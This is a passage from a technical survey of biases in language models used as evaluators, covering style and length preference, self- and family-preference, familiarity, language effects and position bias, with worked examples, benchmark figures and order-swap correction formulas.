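The many ties are an advantage only when the texts really are equal. On ordinary pairs, they may partly explain why single scoring did worse in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, since two answers with the same whole-number score count as a tie. The researchers therefore tested another 358 pairs on which people had always named a winner, and averaged the possible scores weighted by their probability, which rarely produces ties. Comparison was still more accurate, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 and 4 for GPT-4o.

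Single scores can also be unstable. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that models rating news summaries used the scale unevenly and gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same summary again. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several judges, describes comparisons as more stable than scores and closer to human judgement.

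*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare machine translations into Chinese separately on fluency, faithfulness to the source and style. With three raters and ties allowed, agreement on fluency reached a kappa of 0.66 for translations from English and 0.76 for those from Russian. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, comparing translations on the same criteria, matched the majority of the raters better than methods that score each translation by its errors. Those methods ran on weaker models in the main comparison, which may explain some of the difference.

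Gao and colleagues credit side-by-side comparison with bringing out nuances, while Tripathi and colleagues object that it amplifies small differences. Both describe the same property, which is useful when the small difference is in fluency and harmful when it is in length or tone.

Side-by-side comparison doesn't help when there is no difference to find between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two answers in a pair nearly equal scores when rating them separately, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when comparing the answers, but often picked a different winner when the comparison was repeated.

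### Length and style

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence of which qualities influence a judge that has several to weigh. In its experiment, GPT-4 compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall preference. Across the chatbots, the overall scores followed the style scores almost perfectly. With a panel of four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and only 0.11 for conciseness. The five qualities are not independent, so a judge may have rated an answer highly for style because it favoured the answer overall.

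Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of the best chatbot and measured how much of its score it lost when GPT-4o-mini judged them against a fixed opponent:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible, with all factual claims kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating in tone | 96% |

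The penalty for short answers is almost five times that for wrong ones. Some of the penalty for shortness may be deserved, because heavily compressed text can be hard to read. The mild penalty for repetition is more surprising given Remeli and Hardt's results, but a narrow vocabulary is much harder to notice than repetition within an answer.

Attending to style is part of judging fluency. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. That is a bad way to rank answers to factual questions, but the preference for good grammar would be correct if fluency were the criterion. Style is more likely to mislead a judge asked about coherence, because a stylish continuation can still contradict the story. Wu and Aji recommend asking about each quality separately. That may not be enough,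 because *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* found that judges mix up criteria even when explicitly told to ignore a given problem.

Experimenters can control length directly, as Draxler and colleagues did, but they can't remove vocabulary or tone in the same way.

### Preference for the judge's own writing

A judge may also favour texts that it wrote itself, even without being told who wrote them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with votes from Chatbot Arena. When voters preferred GPT-4's own reply to another model's, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the highest of the eight models tested.

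An unbiased judge can also get a high score on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90 of 100 pairs, voters recognise the better reply nine times in ten, and the judge always picks it. Voters then prefer GPT-4's reply in 82 pairs, and the judge agrees in 81 of them. Voters prefer the other reply in 18 pairs, but they are mistaken in 9 of these, so the judge agrees in only 9. The judge's score is $0.99 - 0.50 = 0.49$.

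Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked such studies for a related problem. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it then votes for its own wrong answer, the reason may be confusion rather than self-preference. So they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and asked again. Only the surplus of votes for its own answer counts as self-preference:

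$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's inferior answer})$$

They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. The rest was unevenly distributed. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19.3 points more often than for other models'. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries in nearly half of cases, but for other models' inferior summaries even more often.

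*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, meaning models of the same series, such as Llama or Qwen. Judges from four families compared the same answers, and each family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with judges from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. Looking only at how much each judge favoured its own family over the others would have made Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest. Measured against the other families' judges, both had a bias of 7.6 points. Adding human verdicts on the same answers to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

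These findings are compatible, because a judge may favour a substitute answer from a related model almost as much as its own. The test by Roytburg and colleagues would then miss a preference for the whole family. The family preference is the more common problem for experimenters, because they can easily avoid using a model to judge itself but will find it harder to avoid every related model.

### Familiar text

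Texts from the same model or family are familiar to the judge, meaning that it assigns high probability to their wording. Familiarity is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a text is easy to predict. Perplexity equals $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the text's average log-probability under the judge. Garces Arias and colleagues report the same average as coherence, but their probabilities don't come from the judge.

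Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of judges with those of human voters. Four of the six open models in this part of the study favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and whether they had written it themselves made little difference. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did. This suggests that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text. The researchers couldn't test this for GPT-4, the model with the highest self-preference score, because they had no access to its perplexities.

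Awuni and colleagues found a similar connection between familiarity and bias. Judges gave the tokens in answers from their own family a geometric mean probability of about 50%, against 25% for answers from other families. When the analysis controlled for these probabilities, the estimated bias toward a judge's own family fell by 61%. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, since text from the same family could be both easier to predict and better by the judge's standards.

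### Answers in different languages

If familiarity drives the choice, judges should be biased against texts in languages that are rare in their training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions in 15 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer in different languages and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, so they favoured English regardless of which answer was correct. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, almost always favoured English, whereas M-Prometheus, a model trained for judging in many languages, almost always favoured the other language.

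Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, the model still favoured English answers more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Language made the largest additional difference for Yoruba, and a much smaller one for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in measuring perplexity would make the separate effect of language look larger than it is. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models split words into more tokens in some languages than in others.

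Two continuations of one passage will normally be in the same language, so a preference for English is rarely a direct problem. How accurately a model judges within each language matters more. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen models did little better than guessing. The judges were comparing exam answers, which test knowledge as well as reading, so the differences may be larger or smaller for fluency.

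### Why familiarity is hard to separate from fluency

"She asked to the owner when would leave the next boat" is both unidiomatic and improbable. A judge that chose the more probable text would rightly reject it, so a preference for predictable text isn't necessarily a bias when the question is about fluency. It is a bias when the judge prefers the more expected wording of two equally natural texts, or prefers a predictable text that is worse, such as a repetitive one.

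In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) measured how much more strongly models favour probable sentences than people do. They had models score sentences written from structured data, subtracted the human scores, and correlated the difference with the probability of each sentence. A correlation of 0 means that the judge overrates probable sentences no more than improbable ones.

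| Judge | Fluency | Relevance | Coverage of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The bias was smallest for fluency, which makes sense if probability is partly a legitimate sign of fluency, but it did not disappear. Coherence probably lies somewhere in between. A sentence that contradicts the story should be less probable after the opening, but so is a surprising plot turn that fits the story well. The figures for GPT-3.5 are approximate, because Ohi and colleagues had to use Llama 2's probabilities instead of GPT-3.5's.

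A cleaner experiment would vary how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues suggest. Researchers can at least use an answer key to make sure that two exam answers are both correct, but only human readers can confirm that two texts are equally fluent, and their sense of what sounds natural depends partly on what they are used to reading.

Side-by-side comparison explains only part of the distortion, because judges also prefer familiar wording when they score texts one at a time. Ohi and colleagues found this bias in single scores, and Stureborg and colleagues found it in single scores of news summaries. Rating each text alone may keep an assertive tone from influencing a judge, but it does not remove the preference for probable wording.

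## How much the order of the candidates changes the choice

When a judge compares two texts, one has to come first, and the order can change the choice. A judge may prefer the plain sentence when it reads Marta's two continuations in one order, and the one about the "seasoned traveller" when it reads them in the other. How often this happens depends on the judge and on how close the two texts are. Published figures also depend on what the researchers count.

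### Three measures on ten pairs

In this invented example, a judge compares ten pairs of texts, X and Y, once in each order, and may call them equally good.

| Pair | Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | same text |
| 2 | X | X | same text |
| 3 | Y | Y | same text |
| 4 | Y | Y | same text |
| 5 | X | Y | first text both times |
| 6 | X | Y | first text both times |
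| 7 | Y | X | second text both times |
| 8 | Y | X | second text both times |
| 9 | X | tie | decided in one order only |
| 10 | tie | X | decided in one order only |

The first-slot rate is the share of choices that went to the text shown first. The judge named a winner in 18 of its 20 answers, and 9 of those winners were shown first, so the rate is 50%.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred text changed with the order. It excludes pairs 9 and 10, which did not have a winner in both orders. Pairs 5 to 8 flipped, so the rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

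The share of pairs decided in both orders is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Judged by its first-slot rate alone, this judge has no position bias at all, yet it contradicted itself on half the pairs it decided. The reason is that flips toward the first slot and flips toward the second cancel. In a strict forced choice, let $F$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first text both times and $S$ the share on which it picks the second text both times. On all other pairs it picks each slot once. Then

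$$\text{first-slot rate} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{F-S}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = F+S$$

The first-slot rate is 50% whenever $F$ and $S$ are equal, however large they are. But it does set a minimum for the flip rate, which can't be smaller than the difference between $F$ and $S$. Phi-4's first-slot rate on continuations was 58.1%, so its choice must have flipped on at least 16% of pairs. The actual figure was about 22%.

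Ties can make a judge look more stable than it is. Suppose the judge had answered "tie" in one of the two orders on pairs 5, 6 and 7. Only pairs 1 to 4 and pair 8 would then have a winner in both orders, and the flip rate would drop from 50% to 20%. But the judge would still have picked the same text twice on only four pairs out of ten. A low flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of pairs that have a winner in both orders, which in this example would fall from 80% to 50%. The ties may still be the right answer if the texts are equally good.

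Some researchers count any change of verdict, including a change between a winner and a tie. By that count, the verdict changed for six of the ten pairs in both the original table and the altered version. A judge can't lower this count by answering "tie" in only one of the two orders, but a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly consistent.

### The first measurements, in 2023

The best-known early demonstration comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They compared the answers of Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT and of Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The judges were GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the higher score won. The researchers told the judge in the prompt not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement.

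| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when its answers came second, but on only two when they came first. A test that used only one order could have shown a large win for either chatbot. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer, while ChatGPT tended to favor the second. In the second row of the table, Vicuna's win rate against Alpaca was the same in both positions because the four results that changed cancelled out.

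In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues called GPT-3.5 twice on each of their 80 opening questions to get pairs of answers from the same model, some so similar that people could not tell which was better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, for 23.8%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%.

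Consistency also depended on the form of the answer. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a choice, as Wang and colleagues did, GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose to 55.0%.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 favored whichever of two chatbot answers about business etiquette in Japan came first. With answer A first, it called A more detailed and pointed to its advice on dress and language, which B lacked. With B first, it called B more detailed and pointed to its advice on titles and eye contact, which A lacked. Both explanations were accurate but incomplete, since each answer included advice that the other left out.

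The judges gave the same verdict in both orders for 86% of pairs in mathematics and coding, but for only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Of these categories, writing is the closest to judging continuations. Zheng and colleagues found that the judges were often confidently wrong in mathematics, so their consistency there doesn't mean they were good at it.

### Two versions of one story

The most relevant recent test is the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which Lech Mazur (2026) built after GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first text in his everyday comparisons. He said he wanted to shame AI companies into fixing the problem. Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same short story in both orders and also rates both versions from 1 to 7. The judge may decline to name a winner, so this is not a strict forced choice, and the flip rate covers only pairs in which the judge chose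 a winner in both orders.

In the first results, from April 2026, the median model flipped on 45% of those pairs, and the models chose the first story 63% of the time on average. In the version of the benchmark in Mazur's code repository, which has 193 pairs and 36 models, the median flip rate is 41.3%, and the models chose the first story 64.3% of the time on average.

Consider a judge with exactly those two values that decided every pair. By the formulas above, it would pick the first story both times on 35% of pairs, the second story both times on 6%, and the same story in both orders on the remaining 59%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. A judge that ignored the stories and picked the first one at random 64.3% of the time would flip on

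$$0.643^2 + 0.357^2 \approx 54\%$$

of pairs. The typical model therefore does respond to the differences between the stories, but its flip rate isn't very far below that of a judge that never read them.

GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate in the April run, 66%, compared with the 50% that random choices would have produced. A rate well above 50% is only possible if the judge favors one position strongly enough to override the text in most pairs.

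In Mazur's worked example, a pair called "midnight bakery", GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting answered 1 in both orders, so it chose a different version of the story each time. Someone who didn't check which version each 1 referred to might have taken the repeated answer for a sign of reliability.

The judges favoured the first story in their ratings as well as their choices. On average, they rated a story 0.26 points higher when it came first, so they were not merely breaking ties. Mistral Large 3 was an exception and clearly favoured the second story.

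The lowest flip rate, 20%, belonged to Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, but this model decided only 55% of the pairs. It is almost the same case as the altered version of the invented table. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all pairs on which it chose the same story twice:

$$0.55 \times (1-0.20) = 44\%$$

A judge that decided every pair and flipped at the median rate of 45% would have chosen the same candidate in both orders for 55% of pairs. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best performers because they had low flip rates and decided a reasonable share of pairs.

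The versions in each pair are deliberately similar, so the figures apply well to comparisons between drafts that differ in a few phrases, but poorly to comparisons between a strong system and a weak one. The test also has no answer key, so a model that always chose the same version may have done so for a bad reason. Mazur had not tested longer stories at the time of the announcement. He did not have people judge the stories, but when readers asked about people, he pointed to research showing that order also matters in surveys and song contests, and thought that people looked less biased than the models.

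### Close pairs and unequal pairs

A small model of the judge shows why closeness matters so much. Suppose the judge sees text X as better than text Y by an amount $d$, and adds a bonus $b$ to whatever stands first. With X first, it chooses X if $d+b>0$. With Y first, it chooses X only if $d>b$. The two answers therefore disagree whenever

$$|d| < b$$

If the first story gets a bonus of 0.26 rating points, as in Mazur's average, a story that the judge rates half a point better wins in both orders, but one that it rates a tenth of a point better wins only when it comes first. The same bonus can therefore change many choices in an experiment where the candidates are close in quality and none in an experiment where they are far apart.

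In early experiments, the order of the answers affected GPT-4's verdicts more when the candidates were closer in quality. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed its verdict on 46% of questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and on 5% when it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca. Its verdicts were unstable when the scores it gave the two answers were at most one point apart and fairly stable when they were at least three points apart. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a chatbot of similar strength, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

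In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied the quality gap with 15 judges and more than 100,000 judgements. They compared answers from about 40 models with those of a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B for chatbot questions and a human for software design. GPT-4 preferred the same answer in both orders on 82% of the chatbot comparisons and 83% of the software design ones. These figures are much higher than Mazur's, as one would expect when the models range from GPT-4 to some very weak ones.

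The quality gap is the distance between one half and a model's overall win rate against the fixed opponent, counting ties and flips as half wins. For example, if a model wins seven of ten comparisons in both orders, loses one in both orders, and the judge's choice flips with the order in the other two, its win rate is 80% and the gap is 0.3. Consistency rose with the gap for every judge. On the chatbot questions, the gap explained about as much of the variation in consistency as which judge was used. The length of the texts explained almost none of it.

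Part of this relationship is built into the definition, however. Flips count as half wins, so they pull the win rate toward one half and shrink the measured gap. Let $w$ and $l$ be the shares of comparisons that the model wins and loses in both orders, and $c$ the share that flip. If there are no ties, then $w+l+c=1$, and

$$\text{gap} = \left|w+\tfrac{c}{2}-\tfrac12\right| = \tfrac12|w-l| \le \tfrac12(1-c)$$

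Consistency, $1-c$, is therefore at least twice the gap. A model with a gap of 0.4 must have a consistency of at least 80%, regardless of the judge. The score differences in the experiment by Wang and colleagues have a related weakness, because they come from the same judge whose stability is being tested.

A better test varies the difficulty of the choice directly. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) did this with 7,609 factual questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easy version, the model also received a passage containing the correct answer, and in a harder version it did not. The study also used two collections of English texts on which people had expressed a preference. One contains long answers to open questions, and the other contains pairs of similar replies from a Reddit forum, only one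 of which had changed the mind of the person it addressed.

The table gives the share of cases in which two of their five models chose the better text.

| Task | Phi-4, better text first | Phi-4, better text second | Llama 3.1 8B, better text first | Llama 3.1 8B, better text second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question with passage | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Factual question without passage | 63.7% | 76.1% | 66.2% | 28.8% |
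| Long answers | 78.8% | 50.5% | 83.7% | 37.2% |
| Persuasive replies | 17.8% | 82.0% | 41.1% | 75.8% |

When the models were given the passage, order hardly affected Phi-4's choices and moderately affected Llama's. Without the passage, both models became much more sensitive to order, even though the questions and answers were the same. This is the clearest evidence that uncertainty increases position bias. Llama's figures for this task are less certain than the other figures because it often failed to give a valid answer.

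Labruna and colleagues say the bias grows exponentially with difficulty. Their data support growth, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that it is exponential.

### The favoured slot changes with the task

Phi-4's position bias varied with the kind of text. It tended to choose the first text when it compared long answers, as it did with continuations of web pages in the experiment by Draxler and colleagues. With persuasive replies, it chose the second text about four times in five. All five models in the study did better on those replies when the more persuasive one came second. The models were given the two replies without the post that had prompted them, which made an already subjective choice harder.

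Shi and colleagues found similar changes within a single judge. On chatbot answers, Claude 3 Haiku chose the same text in both orders for 57% of pairs and mildly favored the text shown second. On software design, it chose the same text for only 23% of pairs and very strongly favored the second. GPT-4 favored neither position much on chatbot answers and slightly favored the first on software design. The judges in this study usually gave the same answer when given the same prompt again, so random variation explains few of the choices that changed with the order.

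The effect of order may depend on the overall quality of the texts as well as the gap between them. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which examined choices between résumés and between colours, reports that models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later options when they were weaker. If the same holds for continuations, a judge could favour the first continuation when both writers are strong and the second when both are weak, even if the gap in quality is the same.

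It is therefore risky to measure a judge's position bias on one kind of text and assume it holds for others. How often a judge picks the first candidate among chatbot answers is weak evidence of how often it will do so among stories, and a rate measured on polished stories may not apply to rough ones.

### Fluency, coherence and naturalness

Few researchers have measured position bias separately for each quality that matters in a continuation. Liusie and colleagues did so for machine-written news summaries, using small models from before 2024 and two wordings of the question. The table shows how often each model chose the summary listed first.

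| Judge | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 37–43% | 39–40% |
| Flan-T5, larger version | 18–24% | 13–17% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | 29–31% | 18–19% |

All three judges chose the second summary more often than the first. The accompanying text describes set-ups that chose the first option 80% of the time, but every first-option rate for these summaries is below 50%. The judges could not declare a tie, so the rate at which they chose the first summary sets a minimum for how often swapping the order changed their choice. For Llama 2, that minimum is 38% of pairs when the question was about coherence and 62% when it was about fluency. The fluency figure may be higher because the summaries differed less in fluency than in coherence.

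Both larger models favored one position more strongly than the small Flan-T5 did. Liusie and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why the larger models ranked the summaries no better than the small one.

A more recent experiment seems at first to find the opposite for fluency. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (November 2026) published 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria. The criterion closest to fluency is naturalness, meaning which answer is more human-like, though a fluent text can still sound like a machine. Another is relevance, meaning which answer better completes the user's request. Twelve judges rated each pair on all five criteria in one reply, with ties allowed on any criterion, and then rated it again with the answers in reverse order.

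Mikhailov and colleagues summarise the lean toward the first or second answer as a position score. A verdict for the first answer counts as +1, a verdict for the second as −1 and a tie as 0, and the score is the average of these values over both orders. The lean toward the first answer was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06).

| Criterion | Position score | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Same verdict in both orders |
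|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.20 | 17.9% | 2.9% | 61.9% |
| Naturalness | +0.06 | 13.2% | 8.6% | 65.5% |
| Overall quality | +0.12 | 16.4% | 5.4% | 70.3% |

The twelve judges picked the same slot twice on 21.8% of pairs for naturalness and on 20.8% for relevance, so true flips were about equally common. The score for naturalness is small because far more flips went to the second answer than they did for relevance, and these offset the ones that went to the first, as in the invented table. The judges were slightly more consistent on naturalness because they changed less often between a tie and a winner.

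A researcher who needs only a win rate over many pairs may still prefer the criterion with more balanced flips, because they distort a single-order comparison less. For someone choosing between two particular texts, the two criteria are about equally unreliable.

The judges themselves differed much more than the criteria did. The table shows six of the twelve, averaged over criteria and languages.

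| Judge | Position score | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

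Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 both score almost zero, but Qwen3-32B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 13%. Most of Qwen3-32B's changes were between a tie and a winner.

In PRIMEAPE, GPT-5 picked the same slot in both orders on only about 7% of pairs, usually the second slot. The later GPT-5.4 flipped in this way on 66% of the story pairs it decided in Mazur's benchmark, usually picking the first story. Some of the contrast may be a real change between versions, but the tests differ even more than the models do. PRIMEAPE's answers come from different chatbots and often differ a great deal in length and content, while Mazur's stories differ only by light edits. Ties also affect the two figures differently, because PRIMEAPE counts flips as a share of all pairs with valid verdicts and Mazur leaves out undecided pairs.

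Position bias in PRIMEAPE also varied with language. The score was +0.21 for English and +0.07 for Hindi, but Mikhailov and colleagues caution that the English part has more instructions, different types of task and answers from older chatbots. Their averages include three small judges that often gave no valid verdict, two of which were among the judges that leaned most strongly toward the first slot. An experimenter using one of the stronger judges in the table can expect fewer flips than the averages suggest on pairs like these, and many more on two close drafts of the same passage.

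## Where order effects come from and how they are corrected

A model judge can still be useful if its bias is known. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how strongly the order of the candidates affects its choices, and then subtract that effect. This works if the effect is regular, and experiments from 2026 suggest that much of it is.

### Slot or label

In the usual prompt, the first candidate is labeled A and the second B, so a judge that keeps choosing the second text may be responding to the text's position or to its letter. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, describe a case in which the letter was responsible. They had a small Llama 2 model classify 10,000 snippets from film reviews, half positive and half negative. The prompt listed "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" and ended with an open parenthesis, so that the next token would be one of the letters.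 The model classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly, but only 15% of the negative ones.

It might have favoured positive answers, the last option or the letter B. Papadatos and Freedman rearranged the options to find out:

| Options in the order shown | Answer that Llama 2 favoured |
|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
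| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

Only the letter is the same in all four rows. With P and N in place of A and B, accuracy was 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones, and the average rose from about 58% to 86%. It may have helped that the new letters are the initials of the answers, but two continuations of a story have no such initials. One reader of the post, a former tutor, guessed that test writers make B the right answer too often and that the model learned to favor B from their tests.

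Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, looked for the same effect in 20 models that answered exam questions with four or five options. LLaMA-30B's score on one exam rose from 53% to 68% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41% when they moved every correct answer to D. With every correct answer at A, LLaMA-30B outscored GPT-3.5 tested the same way.

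To separate the causes, they shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another, where GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option in full. They calculated the share of correct answers the model found at each of A, B, C and D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of those four shares. For GPT-3.5 it was 5.5 percentage points with the normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias was label bias. But LLaMA-30B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three exams, perhaps because a preference for a slot and a preference for a letter had partly cancelled each other out when the letters were present.

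Removing the option letters isn't a good remedy for a judge of continuations. Without them, the researchers had to choose the option whose text the open models found most probable, and accuracy usually fell. With two continuations, this method would simply pick the more predictable one.

Neutral labels help somewhat. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which "Response B" won about 61% of choices between two options across eight models. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, but a noticeable preference often remained.

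Order effects also occur when a judge scores one text at a time. Picking one of several described scores is also a multiple-choice question, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the scores were listed affected the result for six judges on four datasets.

Whether the bias comes from a text's position or its letter makes little difference if the only aim is to correct the verdicts. Swapping the two texts while the letters stay in place gives each text a turn in both positions and under both letters.

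### How the design of language models makes order matter

A language model builds its representation of each token through attention, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. In nearly all current models this attention is causal, meaning a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first candidate can therefore affect how the model represents the second, but not the reverse. The model also uses a position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that causal attention and position encoding are the only two components that treat a text differently according to its place.

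In tests with 20 search results, causal attention mostly favoured text far from the answer, while the most common position encoding favoured text close to it. These opposite effects would help explain why some judges favour the first slot and others the second, but this explanation doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in a given model.

Their remedy, PINE, changes both components without retraining the model:

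1. The tokens of each candidate can draw on the whole of the other candidate. Inside a candidate, attention remains causal, so the order of its own words still counts.
2. The model processes each candidate as if it came last, with the other one before it.
3. For the tokens that follow the candidates, including the verdict, the model places the candidate that attracts more attention closer. It measures this attention without any information about position and averages it over the candidate's length.

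The calculation no longer uses the order in the prompt, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the output is the same in either order. Their proof covers reordering fixed pieces of text. If those pieces include the letters A and B, relabelling the candidates changes the pieces, so the model could still prefer one letter.

PINE was tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Without PINE, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters chose the better answer 87.2% of the time when it came first and 75.7% when it came second. With PINE, it chose the better answer 82.9% of the time in either order, slightly above the average of those two figures.

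PINE's reported gains are 8 to 10 points for most models on pairs that test reasoning, but they are measured against an oddly low score for random order. Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% with the better answer first, 80.3% with it second, and 78.9% in random order. A random mixture should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, about 84%. Against that average, PINE's 87.6% is a gain of less than 4 points, and the gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 almost disappears.

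PINE takes about twice as long as a normal judgement, so it saves no time compared with asking in both orders. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't offer for their commercial judges.

### What an order swap recovers

Most experimenters can only change the prompt, so they ask the judge twice, once with the texts in each order. To analyse the two answers, let $p$ be the probability that the judge chooses the text shown first. The log-odds of that choice are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the judge is equally likely to choose either text and positive when it is more likely to choose the first.

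Suppose that the log-odds are the sum of two numbers. One is $d$, the quality gap as the judge perceives it, counted in favour of text X. The other is $b$, the position bias, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. When X comes first, the log-odds of choosing the first text are

$$L_1 = d + b$$

After the swap, Y comes first. The gap now counts against the first text, but the bias still favours it:

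$$L_2 = -d + b$$

Half the difference is the gap, and half the sum is the bias:

$$d = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

If $d = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, the log-odds of choosing X are 1.2 when X comes first, so the judge chooses X with probability 0.77. When Y comes first, the log-odds of choosing Y are 0.4, so the judge chooses X with probability 0.40. A judge that always writes the likelier answer therefore names X in the first order and Y in the second. These verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability of choosing X across the two orders is above 0.5, which still favours X.

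| Gap $d$ | Bias $b$ | Probability of X when first | Probability of X when second | Written verdicts | Probability of X without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | X, then Y | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.40 | X, then Y | 0.60 |
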